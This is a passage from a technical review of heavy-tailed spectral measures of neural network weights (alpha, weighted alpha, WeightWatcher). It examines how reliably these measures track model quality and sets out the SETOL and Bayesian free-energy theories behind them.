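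*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), also by Martin and Mahoney, reports fits for nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 network designs. Between 70% and 80% had an alpha between 2 and 4, and another 10% to 20% had an alpha below 2. The paper associates smaller values with better generalisation and does not treat the matrices below 2 as faulty, whereas the present rule would give them an overfitting warning. Some would be borderline cases. The 2018 paper lists alphas of 1.95, 1.97 and 1.98 for one layer in each of three widely used VGG image classifiers, and the fit alone could produce differences this small from 2.

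A layer's shape also affects its alpha. The random range is narrower when Q is larger, so a long, thin matrix tends to have a steeper tail than a square one, even if both have learned equally well. Hu and colleagues showed this with untrained networks, whose layers are all equally undertrained. The standard method still gave some layers much higher alphas than others. The final layer's alpha also rose as they made the network wider, which increased that layer's aspect ratio.

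The same bias appears after training. The final layer of an image classifier with 100 classes may have 512 by 100 weights, so Q is 5.12. Hu and colleagues found that this layer had a higher alpha in two trained networks than well-trained layers usually do, and they argue that the standard method wrongly classifies it as poorly trained. They did not measure the layer's quality independently, but a training experiment supports their argument. They used a method that gives layers with a higher alpha a higher learning rate, meaning larger weight updates. The test accuracy of one VGG network fell from 74.19% to 73.22% when they applied the method to layers with extreme shapes as well.

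To correct this, they cut each matrix into overlapping blocks with the same aspect ratio, pool the blocks' eigenvalues and fit alpha to the pooled spectrum. The untrained layers then received almost identical alphas, and the training method no longer lost accuracy when it included every layer. Square blocks worked best in their tests. The user still has to choose the size and number of blocks, and both choices affected the benefit in their experiments on compressing a language model. Without such a correction, comparing a layer's alpha with those of other layers of the same shape is safer than using a universal limit of 5 or 6.

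### Why shape and scale need separate measures

Alpha describes the shape of the tail but not its scale. Two layers can have the same alpha even if every eigenvalue of one is a hundred times larger than the corresponding eigenvalue of the other. To compare whole models, Martin and colleagues combine the two properties in a measure called weighted alpha, which they average over the L weight matrices of a network:

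weighted alpha = (1/L) Σ α × log λmax

A related measure, the log alpha-norm, uses every eigenvalue of a layer instead of only the largest. It raises each eigenvalue to the power alpha, adds the results and takes the logarithm:

log alpha-norm = log Σ λᵢ^α

If a layer's only eigenvalues were 1, 2, 4 and 8 and its alpha were 1.96, then, using base-10 logarithms, its log alpha-norm would be about 1.90 and its contribution to weighted alpha would be 1.96 × log 8, or about 1.77. The two are close because the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum in the log alpha-norm. The model's score is again an average over its layers, and smaller values of both measures are supposed to indicate a better model.

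Both measures depend on how the user normalises the weights. If N is 1,000, dividing WᵀW by N reduces the base-10 logarithm of λmax by 3. For a layer with an alpha of 4, this lowers α × log λmax by 12. Comparing models makes sense only if all of them use the same normalisation. Martin and colleagues use the eigenvalues of WᵀW without dividing by N.

A combined score can also improve when a layer gets worse. Suppose a layer has an alpha of 3 and a largest eigenvalue of 100, so it contributes 3 × log₁₀ 100 = 6 to the weighted alpha sum. A faulty compression step then raises alpha to 6 and shrinks the largest eigenvalue to 5, which changes the contribution to 6 × log₁₀ 5, or about 4.2. Weighted alpha has fallen, which normally indicates improvement, but the layer's spectrum is closer to random than before. Martin and colleagues use the term "scale collapse" for a sharp change in the norms of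 a few layers while the others barely change. To find such layers, they examine alpha and log λmax separately for each layer.

An average can also hide one abnormal layer. If nineteen layers have an alpha of 3 and one has an alpha of 12, the mean is 3.45, which looks normal. WeightWatcher produces a table with one row per layer and a summary of averages. The summary is meant for comparing related models, so a user looking for a fault has to read the table.

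### Convolutional and embedding layers

The weights of a fully connected layer already form a matrix, but those of a convolutional layer do not. A layer with 3-by-3 filters, 128 input channels and 256 output channels has one 256-by-128 matrix for each of the nine positions in the filter. Martin and colleagues describe three ways to obtain its spectrum:

- analyse the nine matrices separately, which gives 128 eigenvalues for each;
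- stack them into one tall matrix, although there is more than one way to do this;
- apply a Fourier transform first, which is mathematically sound but slow.

They analysed each slice separately because they had thousands of matrices to process. WeightWatcher did the same until version 0.4, which pooled the eigenvalues of all the slices into one spectrum. The example layer now gives a single alpha from 1,152 eigenvalues instead of nine alphas from 128 each. An option restores the old behaviour, so comparing a result with the 2020 paper requires knowing which method produced it. Some layers remain too small for either method. The first layer of a colour-image network has three input channels, so with 3-by-3 filters even the pooled spectrum has only 27 eigenvalues.

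Convolutional layers usually start with smaller weights than fully connected ones. To put both on the same scale, Martin and colleagues multiply each slice by k/√2, where k is the filter's width. For 3-by-3 filters, this makes every eigenvalue 4.5 times larger. The rescaling changes the norms and weighted alpha, but not alpha.

The embedding layer of a language model, which turns each token into a list of numbers, often lacks the scaling that other layers receive at the start of training. In the first GPT model, the largest eigenvalue was between about 10 and 100 in most layers but around 100,000 in the embedding layer. Martin and colleagues therefore left the embedding layers out of their averages for the GPT models.

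### When the fit is unreliable

The method for estimating alpha works best for values that give no cause for concern. Martin and Mahoney tested it on random matrices whose tail exponents they knew from theory. The estimates were good for very heavy tails, drifted away from the theory for moderate ones and became unreliable for light ones. They concluded that the method works reasonably well only for alphas between about 1.5 and 3.5. Martin and colleagues later described it as very good between 2 and 4 and imprecise outside that range, especially above it. For values well above 6, they trust the estimate to show that alpha is large, but not its exact value. An alpha of 12 therefore does not show that a layer is twice as undertrained as one with an alpha of 6.

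Within the range where the method works, a power law seems to be a reasonable description. Martin and Mahoney compared it with exponential, stretched exponential and log-normal curves for the fully connected layers of standard ImageNet models. In every case the best fit was a power law or a truncated power law, which falls off faster at the far end. The truncated form was more common when alpha was small. According to the WeightWatcher documentation, an ordinary power-law fit gives too high an alpha for such layers, so some that should fall below the lower warning line of 2 may appear above it. The tool also offers a truncated fit.

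A high alpha can also come from a spectrum that is not random. One layer of InceptionV3, another image classifier, had an alpha of 5.26, which is above the strictest warning line. Its spectrum has two humps, and Martin and Mahoney attribute the high value to the dip between them. Other spectra have a heavy tail that bends, so a single power law fits only the last few eigenvalues and alpha comes out too large. Prakash and Martin found that in a small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), the power law extended over the whole spectrum, leaving no separate tail to fit. They also warn that correlation traps can distort alpha.

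The documentation recommends plotting each layer's spectrum and checking that the fitted line covers a reasonable part of the tail. A small D is a further sign of a good fit. The documentation's author usually discards any alpha above 8 as spurious, but a nearly random layer can also produce such a value. Dropping these layers without looking at their plots may therefore remove the model's worst-trained layers from the analysis.

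## When do spectral measures track a model's quality, and when do they mislead?

According to HT-SR, a better model should have a smaller alpha and a smaller weighted alpha. The main evidence comes from Charles Martin, who wrote WeightWatcher, and collaborators, who found strong correlations between these measures and the accuracy of published models. Independent researchers have since tested the measures on networks they trained or altered themselves, with mixed results. The results depend mostly on how the compared models differ, for example in depth, training data or training settings.

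### The 2021 survey of public models

In a 2021 survey in *Nature Communications*, Martin and colleagues analysed the weights of hundreds of public models without training any networks or using any test data. They computed four measures for every weight matrix, averaged each one over the layers, and compared the averages with the accuracies that others had reported for the same models. They did not check those accuracies themselves.

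Their most detailed comparison covers three families of ImageNet classifiers: VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Models in a family share a basic design and differ mainly in depth. To test whether a measure ranks the models by accuracy, the researchers used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the models in pairs. Tau is −1 if the model with the smaller value is the more accurate one in every pair, 0 if this is true in half of the pairs, and +1 if it is true in none.

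| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha | Log alpha-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper's table counts six VGG models, but its plot covers eight, and these values of tau fit eight.)

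ResNet-1K, a larger set of ResNets from another repository, gives the most reliable comparison because its 19 models form 171 pairs. Weighted alpha ordered about 162 of them correctly and the spectral norm about 153, so the power-law fit helped, but the spectral norm alone was already right about 90% of the time. For VGG, the spectral norm did best, because it tied with weighted alpha on tau and a straight-line fit using it explained 98% of the variation in accuracy, against 92% for weighted alpha. The perfect scores for DenseNet are weaker evidence than they seem, since a random ordering of four models is exactly right one time in 24.

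Depth may explain part of these correlations. In each of the three families, the deepest network that Martin and colleagues plot is the most accurate and the shallowest is the least accurate. A user could probably get much of the ranking right by counting layers, without looking at the weights.

The survey's supplement contains a wider test of 211 models in 27 groups, each consisting of one network design trained on one dataset. Measured by tau, weighted alpha ranked the models better than the spectral norm in 16 groups, worse in 8 and equally well in 3. The table below gives some of the more extreme results. As before, negative values agree with the theory.

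| Design and dataset | Models | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet, ImageNet | 14 | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 12 | −0.09 | −0.85 |
| SqueezeNext, ImageNet | 6 | +0.33 | −0.73 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 20 | −0.79 | −0.66 |
| VGG, ImageNet | 12 | −0.79 | −0.42 |
| SENet, CUB-200 | 6 | −0.87 | +0.20 |
| ResNet, CUB-200 | 6 | −1.00 | +0.33 |

On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, weighted alpha's correlation with model quality had the wrong sign for both designs, while the spectral norm ranked the models almost perfectly, but those groups of models are small. The VGG result is harder to dismiss, because weighted alpha had a tau of −0.93 in the smaller VGG set but only −0.42 in this larger one.

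These group results are a better guide than the averages in the main text. The averages include only groups in which the measure moved in the predicted direction. They also give a mean R² of about 3.9, although R² cannot exceed 1. Martin and colleagues also removed two EfficientNet models that looked like outliers and a whole series of ResNeXt models in which the norms showed no trend.

They advise caution when comparing very different designs, because alpha varies across the layers in a different pattern in each. In VGG networks, it rises from about 2 in the first convolutional layers to about 5 in the later ones, then drops to 2–2.5 in the fully connected layers. In the 152-layer ResNet, it stays near 2 until close to the end. In DenseNets, it varies erratically and can reach about 8. An alpha that is normal for one design could therefore look like a fault in another.

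The survey has much less evidence on language models. Weighted alpha broadly fell as GPT-2 models grew, with values of 9.62, 9.74, 7.67 and 7.17 for the four sizes from smallest to largest. The plain average of alpha barely changed across the three largest (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81).

### Simpson's paradox in the contest models

Models from a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference make it possible to separate the effect of depth from that of training settings. Entrants had to predict how well networks generalise, and the organisers released about 150 image classifiers, which Martin and Mahoney (2021) analysed in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*. The first task used networks similar to VGG, trained on CIFAR-10. The second used Network-in-Network models, trained on photographs of house numbers. The models come in groups whose members have the same depth and differ mainly in training settings,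 such as the batch size or the penalty on large weights.

In the second task, Martin and Mahoney found a Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within each group but reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose two networks of one depth have accuracies of 90% and 92% and alphas of 3.5 and 3.2, and two networks of another depth have accuracies of 94% and 96% and alphas of 5.0 and 4.7. At each depth, the more accurate network has the smaller alpha, as HT-SR predicts. But the second pair has higher accuracies and larger alphas than the first, so tau for all four networks is +0.33. The pooled trend mostly reflects the difference in depth.

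The contest models behaved the same way. In the second task, average alpha fell as accuracy rose within every group, but it rose with accuracy when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups. The spectral norm did the opposite. Neither measure reversed in the first task. The next table gives tau within each group.

| Task and group | Layers | Log spectral norm | Average alpha | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
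| Task 1, group 0 | 4 | +0.41 | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| Task 1, group 1 | 5 | +0.73 | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Task 1, group 2 | 5 | +0.73 | −0.52 | +0.70 |
| Task 1, group 5 | 8 | +0.60 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Task 1, group 6 | 8 | +0.59 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Task 1, group 7 | 9 | +0.61 | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| Task 2, group 2 | 13 | +0.01 | −0.74 | −0.75 |
| Task 2, group 6 | 7 | +0.36 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| Task 2, group 9 | 10 | +0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
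| Task 2, group 10 | 10 | +0.60 | −0.67 | −0.38 |

The spectral norm did very well in the survey, but it is misleading in almost every group. Among networks of equal depth, those with smaller norms are usually worse.

Martin and Mahoney's solution is weighted alpha, which combines the shape of the spectrum with its scale. When they plotted it for all the models of the second task, the reversal disappeared. They suggest that this explains weighted alpha's success in the survey. But within the groups of the second task, weighted alpha did slightly worse than plain alpha, with an average tau of −0.53 compared with −0.63. In the first task its average was +0.11, with values close to zero in most groups and strongly wrong in one. Plain alpha did better in eight of the ten groups, probably because the norm's trend in the wrong direction partly cancels alpha's trend in the right one.

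Martin and Mahoney think that many networks in the first task may be overtrained, because their test accuracy tends to drop as their training accuracy approaches 100%. Overtraining may explain the failure, but a user who has only the weights cannot check for it. The good results for plain alpha need confirmation on other models, because Martin and Mahoney adopted the measure after a preliminary analysis of these same networks and left layers with an alpha of 8 or more out of the average.

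### Corrupted labels and different training settings

In *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, Meng and Yao (2021) varied the training data instead. They trained small networks to classify artificial data points generated around two, five or eight class centres, and controlled how far apart the centres were relative to the noise. The spectra had heavy tails when the classes were hard to separate. With easily separated classes, they matched the Marchenko–Pastur curve apart from roughly one spike per class. A network can therefore learn an easy task well and still have a mostly random spectrum.

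Meng and Yao think a heavy tail suggests that the network is extracting useful features when the data are complex but good, as in CIFAR-10, and that it is overfitting when the data are noisy. A user cannot determine which has happened from the tail alone.

In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026), also working independently, tested alpha on networks trained with bad data and with different training settings. The first experiment trained small networks on MNIST digits, with random labels replacing 0% to 100% of the training labels in steps of 5 percentage points and three seeds at each level. The test labels were always correct. Loftus then estimated alpha for one layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs, using the Hill estimator on the largest tenth of its eigenvalues.

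To test the prediction, Loftus left out one noise level at a time, fitted a straight line to the other 20, and used it to predict test accuracy at the missing level. An R² of 1 means that all the predictions were exact, 0 means that they were about as good as guessing the average, and a negative value means that they were worse than guessing the average.

The second experiment used only correct labels. Loftus trained networks with 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), again with three seeds each, and repeated the leave-one-out test.

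| Measure | R² with varying label noise | R² with varying settings |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha of one layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of the same layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Norm of all the weights together | 0.044 | 0.219 |
| Sum of the layers' Frobenius norms | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Largest spectral norm | below 0 | 0.103 |

(The effective rank, like the stable rank, measures how many directions a layer uses.)

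Alpha predicted the effect of label noise almost perfectly, while the norms were nearly useless. Loftus argues that memorising random labels spreads the changes to a network's weights over many directions. In the first layer, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay above the random range when the network was trained on correct labels, compared with 76% when the labels were completely random. Alpha was 6.5 before training, 2.1 after training on correct labels and 3.5 after training on random ones.

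The network with random labels had a test accuracy of 9.9%, no better than chance, yet the layer's alpha of 3.5 is well within the usual range of 2 to 6 for a healthy layer. Loftus's estimates are not strictly comparable with WeightWatcher's, but the result suggests that a fixed threshold could miss even a complete failure. Comparing the layer with its counterpart in a good network would reveal the failure. Meng and Yao classify spectra largely by how far they depart from the random curve. The figures help to reconcile their work with Loftus's, because noisy labels moved more of the spectrum out of the random range but made the tail steeper.

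Loftus turned alpha into a noise detector by calibrating it on five known noise levels. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, the detector estimated noise levels of about 9% and 40% with errors of 3% and 9%, respectively. But calibration requires training several networks of the same design on data with known amounts of noise, which someone with a single downloaded model and no training data cannot do.

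It can also be hard to choose which layer to measure. Loftus recommends the layer that compresses its input most, provided it has at least about 50 eigenvalues. In the MNIST network, two layers both compress their inputs by a factor of two, so the rule does not decide between them. In a ResNet-18, the best predictor was the effective rank of a middle layer, not alpha.

When the training settings varied, every measure explained less than a quarter of the variation in accuracy, and the plain weight norm did slightly better than alpha. The networks' accuracies fell between 91.1% and 98.6%, which left little variation to predict, but Loftus found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where accuracies ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%. The 180 settings include three depths and four widths, so pooling them may hide trends within each depth like those in the contest. A user comparing unrelated models faces the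 same problem.

A good correlation in one set of models is thus weak evidence of a good correlation in another. Alpha is most informative when networks share a design and differ in the quality of their data. It correlated moderately with accuracy in the contest, where depth was fixed and training settings varied. If depth, width and training settings all differ, a small difference in alpha is very weak evidence of which model is better.

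### Tests from 2026, including language models

*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares two language models for which choosing by alpha would have meant picking the worse one. Standard language models use LayerNorm to rescale the signals inside each layer. The paper replaces it with DyT, a function that keeps the signals within fixed bounds. When both models were trained on 118 million tokens of text, WeightWatcher gave an alpha below 6 to 92.2% of the layers in the DyT model and 63.6% of those in the standard model, but the DyT model's loss on held-out text was 27.9% higher. Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing models that differ in design, as these two do.

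In *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, Liu (2026) found a similar problem in a simpler setting. Liu trained small networks to imitate a known function and compared their test errors with the heaviness of their spectral tails. The error did not fall steadily as the tails became heavier, and the networks with the heaviest tails did not consistently have the lowest error. Liu has co-written papers with a collaborator of Martin and Mahoney, so this caution does not come only from outsiders.

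The power-law fit may cause part of the problem, since it is sensitive to the choice of endpoints. For this reason, *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses alpha only as a rough guide for selecting layers.

Other spectral measures may do better. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026), a measure based on free energy had rank correlations with accuracy of −0.66 for the Pythia language models and −0.77 for Qwen3.5, but no correlation for vision transformers.

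### Changing the spectrum directly

A correlation cannot show whether a small alpha contributes to good performance. To test this, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, an independent group in London, altered networks and observed the effect on both alpha and performance (*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, 2026).

Rescaling a network's weights can lower its weighted alpha without changing its outputs. Suppose a network has two weight matrices, no biases, and a function between the matrices that sets negative values to zero. Multiplying the first matrix by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves every output and both layers' alphas the same, but changes the norms. The largest eigenvalue becomes 100 times larger in the first layer and 100 times smaller in the second, so its base-10 logarithm rises by 2 in the first and falls by 2 in the second. If the layers have alphas of 2 and 4, respectively,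 weighted alpha changes by (2 × 2 − 4 × 2)/2 = −2, which makes the network look better even though its behavior is the same.

Mason-Williams and colleagues say that averaging over the layers does not solve the problem for any norm-based measure. That is true of weighted alpha but not of the average log spectral norm, where +2 and −2 cancel, so weighted alpha is easier to distort this way. Ordinary training probably does not produce such extreme rescaling, so the argument does not refute the survey's correlations. But anyone who wanted a model to score well could rescale its layers this way.

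For its main experiments, the group trained 100 networks with six weight matrices each on MNIST, to an average test accuracy of 96.8%. The average alpha of every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, which is in the normal range. The group then replaced one matrix at a time, either with its values from before training or with new random values. Restoring the fourth matrix's starting values lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, while giving it new random values reduced accuracy to about chance.

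Alpha could not tell these two cases apart, and no other measure of the layer's spectrum could have done so reliably, because both replacements are random matrices from the same distribution. The cases differ in how the matrix works with the rest of the network, which examining each layer separately cannot reveal.

In most of the altered networks, alpha rose well above 6, correctly indicating that the layer was untrained. But when the group generated 10,000 random 512 by 512 matrices, a small but noticeable share had an alpha in the normal range of 2 to 6. Some networks with chance-level accuracy also had an alpha of about 5 in the layer that had caused the failure, so a user who relied on the normal range would have judged them acceptable.

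The group repeated the random replacements in larger pretrained models: a ResNet34, a vision transformer, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large. The average rank correlations between alpha and performance were all close to zero, from −0.134 to 0.006. This is limited evidence against HT-SR because every replaced layer was random, so the differences in alpha came mostly from chance and the layers' shapes. The experiment does not test whether alpha can rank normally trained models. It does show that a model can have an untrained layer without a clear drop in accuracy, since many layers of the vision transformer and the GPT-2 models could be random with little effect on performance.

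Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained MNIST networks while holding each layer's singular values fixed. They kept alpha between 2 and 6 in one set of ten networks, between 10 and 12 in a second and between 18 and 20 in a third. All three sets reached about 90% test accuracy, so a small alpha is not necessary for that accuracy. But ordinary networks of the same design reached 96.8%, so fixing the singular values lowered accuracy, and alpha may still be informative when training can change it.

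Finally, the group varied networks' starting spectra. Networks that started with a higher alpha tended to finish with a higher one. Those that started above 6 still learned the task, and some stayed above 6. Some that started between 1 and 3 failed to learn and kept roughly the same alpha. The normal range may therefore depend partly on how starting weights are usually chosen. If a developer used an unusual method, a model that has learned its task well could still have an alpha of 8 left over from its starting weights.

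## Why should the shape of a spectrum be related to quality?

HT-SR is based on observation and does not explain why heavy tails should accompany high accuracy. Researchers have since offered three explanations. SETOL, a theory by Martin and Hinrichs, uses statistical mechanics to relate a layer's contribution to accuracy to its spectrum. A Bayesian account treats the last layer's spectrum as evidence of how easily the network's features explain the training labels. A third account traces heavy tails to random noise in the training algorithm.

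How a user should interpret alpha depends on which of these is right. If the tails come from training noise, for example, two equally good models could have different alphas just because one developer used smaller batches.

### SETOL's picture of a layer

Statistical mechanics predicts the properties of a large system, such as the pressure of a gas, by averaging over its possible microscopic states. Physicists have long applied the same method to learning through the student–teacher model, in which a teacher network with fixed weights supplies the correct answers and a student network learns from them. Averaging over the possible students gives the error of a typical student on new examples. Martin and Hinrichs contrast this approach with statistical learning theory, which bounds the worst-case error, often too loosely to be useful.

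SETOL applies the teacher-student model to one layer at a time. The layer's trained weight matrix is the teacher, and the students are other matrices that could reproduce its outputs. Each layer has a quality, meaning its contribution to the network's accuracy on new data. SETOL approximates the network's accuracy as the product of these qualities, so three layers with qualities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 would give an accuracy of about 92%.

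The theory calculates a layer's quality by averaging over the students' possible correlation matrices. A matrix gets more weight if it matches the teacher's, and also if many different students share it. The calculation assumes very large matrices and a high "temperature", at which the examples constrain the student only loosely. Under these approximations and an assumption about which directions matter, the result depends only on the teacher's spectrum. If the approximations hold, a tool that uses only eigenvalues loses no information about the layer's quality.

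SETOL is semi-empirical because it takes the measured spectrum as an input. It is therefore meant to explain why a heavy-tailed spectrum should accompany good performance, but not why training produces one. Martin and Hinrichs borrow the term "semi-empirical" from nuclear physics and quantum chemistry, where some successful formulas combine theory with measured values.

### The trace-log condition

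The further assumption is that the part of a layer that generalises lies in a limited number of directions, those with the largest eigenvalues. Martin and Hinrichs call this part the effective correlation space. To find it, the user divides every eigenvalue by the average of the whole spectrum, then keeps the largest ones, as many as it takes for their logarithms to add up to zero:

Σ ln(λᵢ / average λ) = 0, summed over the retained eigenvalues

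This is called the trace-log condition because the sum equals the trace of the logarithm of the retained matrix. It means the retained eigenvalues multiply to 1 after the division, so the retained part of the layer stretches some directions and shrinks others but leaves volumes unchanged.

The eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the earlier example have an average of 3.75, and dividing by it gives about 0.27, 0.53, 1.07 and 2.13. The product of the largest two is 2.28, that of the largest three is 1.21, and that of all four is 0.32. The product of the largest three is closest to 1, so the effective correlation space consists of 2, 4 and 8. The power-law fit, by contrast, put all four in the tail.

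According to SETOL, the two methods should select the same eigenvalues when alpha is 2. By the formula for alpha, the average of ln(λ/λmin) over the tail is 1/(α − 1). This is 1 when alpha is 2, so the geometric mean of the tail is e, or about 2.72, times λmin. The trace-log condition makes the geometric mean of the retained eigenvalues equal to the average of the whole spectrum. Both can hold for the same eigenvalues only if the tail starts at 1/e, or about 37%, of the average eigenvalue, which the definition of a power law does not require. Martin (2026) acknowledges in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* that there is no mathematical proof that the two selections converge, and relies on experiments instead.

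### Tests of the condition

Martin and Hinrichs tested SETOL on a small three-layer network and on large published models. They report that the small network showed excellent agreement with the theory's main assumptions, and that alpha aligned closely with the trace-log measure in both the small network and the large models. Martin says their tests also showed that a network could keep its test accuracy when its layers were reduced to the effective correlation space.

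Martin's own paper gives more detailed figures for 30 networks trained on MNIST, with six learning rates and five seeds. Each network has two hidden layers, which gives 60 fits. The trace-log condition selected more eigenvalues than the power-law fit in all 57 cases with an alpha of 2 or more, and fewer in the three with an alpha below 2. SETOL predicts this pattern, although three cases below 2 are very few.

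At the highest learning rate, the first layer's alpha averaged 2.00 over the five seeds, and the difference between the two selections ranged from −10 to +13 eigenvalues. In one of these networks the selections differed by three eigenvalues out of about 160, while in a network with the same seed but another learning rate they differed by 83.

The agreement also depends on how the user scales the eigenvalues. For the five first-layer fits, the average logarithm of the tail eigenvalues was −0.005 when they were divided by the average eigenvalue, almost exactly the zero that the theory requires. Dividing by 300, the length of the layer's shorter side, gave −4.2. Martin says it is an open question why the two scales match.

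Larger models match this pattern less closely, and in some the two selections differ by as many as 50 eigenvalues. Martin and Hinrichs also found layers with an alpha close to 2 in which the two selections started at very different points, and some DenseNet layers with an alpha below 2 in which the difference had the wrong sign.

### Why the boundary should be at 2

Martin's paper gives two arguments for the value 2. Both use ideas from the renormalisation group, a method in physics that simplifies the description of a system by repeatedly discarding fine detail and checking what stays the same.

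One argument divides the tail into bands, each running from some value Λ to 2Λ, and adds up the eigenvalues in each band. Martin calls the total the band's spectral energy. If the density of eigenvalues is Cλ^(−α), the energy is

∫ λ × Cλ^(−α) dλ, from Λ to 2Λ, which is proportional to Λ^(2−α)

When alpha is 2, every band has the same energy, because higher bands contain fewer but larger eigenvalues and the two effects cancel. When alpha is 3, each band has half the energy of the one below it, so the largest eigenvalues matter little. When alpha is 1.5, each band has 1.41 times the energy of the one below it, and a few very large eigenvalues dominate. Martin interprets the first case as a balanced layer, the second as an underfitted one and the third as an overfitted one.

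The other argument is about self-averaging, which means that a quantity's value in one large system is close to its average over many such systems. A power law with an alpha of 2 or less and no upper limit has an infinite mean, so the average of a finite sample depends heavily on its few largest values. If the average of a layer's retained eigenvalues behaves this way, it may reflect accidents of one training run more than the pattern in the data.

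Both arguments single out an alpha of 2 only because they use the average eigenvalue, which Martin arrives at by keeping only the first term of a series for layer quality. Martin's paper also shows that the same calculation for the average of the squared eigenvalues puts the boundary at 3. The measured energies were not equal either. In the five first-layer fits with an average alpha of 2.00, four successive bands had 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80 times the average energy. Martin suggests that the small sample or departures from an exact power law may explain this, and states that the paper does not prove that training converges to an alpha of 2 or that the pattern holds for all designs and datasets.

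A more direct test is to push alpha towards 2 and see whether the network improves. Martin did this with WW-PGD, a procedure that adjusts the tail of each layer's spectrum after every pass through the training data. The experiment used five runs on MNIST with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. With AdamW alone, the first layer's alpha was below 2 for most of the training. Adding WW-PGD brought the layers' alphas closer to 2, but test accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly, so an alpha below 2 did no visible harm in this experiment. In a preliminary test on a badly overfitted network, however, WW-PGD restored test accuracy, so alpha may matter more in networks that already have problems.

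### The Bayesian account

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* approaches the question through the last layer. The rest of the network turns an input into a list of features, and the last weight matrix W turns the features into outputs. Suppose someone keeps the features but draws the last layer's weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The marginal likelihood of the features is the probability that the resulting network would give the training labels. It is high if many ordinary choices of weights would give those labels. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower free energy is better.

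Computing this normally requires the training data. The paper avoids that with an interpolation assumption: the network reproduces its training outputs exactly, using the smallest last-layer weights that can do so. The last layer's weights then hold all the necessary information about how the features relate to the labels. The remaining terms are the same for all models trained on the same dataset, so they cancel when a user compares such models. For a last layer with m outputs, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, what remains is

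F = (c/2m) Σ λᵢ − (1/2m) Σ ln λᵢ + ½ ln(2π/c)

The regulariser c expresses how strongly the bell curve favours small weights. The value of c that minimises F is 1 divided by the average eigenvalue, and it gives

F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

The eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 have an arithmetic mean of 3.75 and a geometric mean of 2.83. The ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean is about 1.33, which gives an F of about 1.56. Four equal eigenvalues have a ratio of 1 and the lowest possible F, about 1.42. The eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 64 have the same geometric mean as the first set but a ratio of 5.9, which raises F to 2.31. One dominant eigenvalue therefore makes the score much worse, which seems to contradict the idea that heavier tails are better.

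The researchers argue that the formula applies only to networks that fit their training data. An untrained layer, whose spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, scores well but generally cannot fit a complex dataset. Fitting the data forces the spectrum away from this random curve. Among the networks that succeed, the free energy favours those whose spectra have moved least. On this account, a heavy tail usually results from learning a difficult task, but a heavier tail is not better in itself.

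The measure therefore cannot show whether a layer has learned anything. When the researchers trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, the free energy did not distinguish the untrained network from the trained ones. It followed the test loss closely only after the network had fitted the training labels.

### How well the free energy ranks models

The researchers compared the last layer's free energy with the HT-SR measures on ImageNet classifiers from torchvision, a standard model library. They used both the older weights from the 2021 survey and the weights available in May 2026. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with accuracy. Negative values support each theory, because better models should have lower scores.

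| Models | Free energy | Weighted alpha | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older DenseNet | −0.80 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Older ResNet | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| Older VGG | +0.81 | −0.98 | +0.95 |
| All older models above | +0.48 | −0.87 | +0.54 |
| Current ResNet | −1.00 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| Current RegNet | −0.92 | +0.33 | −0.30 |
| Current ConvNeXt | −0.80 | +1.00 | +0.40 |
| Current ResNeXt | +0.50 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
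| All current models without dropout or transformers | −0.71 | +0.53 | +0.58 |
| Current models with dropout | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Current vision transformers | +0.14 | +0.07 | +0.77 |

Weighted alpha ranked the older models very well but correlated with quality in the wrong direction for the main group of current ones. The researchers suggest that developers have since tuned the weights so heavily that the older measures no longer work. The free energy did much better on this group, but it failed on VGG and other designs that apply dropout just before the last layer. Dropout switches off random features during training, which may prevent the correlations that the measure depends on.

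The evidence from language models is weaker. The correlations between free energy and accuracy for Pythia and Qwen3.5 come from six models each, and both are below the roughly 0.89 needed for significance at the 5% level with so few models. The models in each family also differ in size, from 410 million to 12 billion weights for Pythia, so size alone would probably rank them well by accuracy. The theory also fits language models less well, because they usually do not reproduce their training data exactly. Their last layers have more outputs than features, which requires a second version of the formula, and its values are not strictly comparable between models with different numbers of features.

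### Image models and language models

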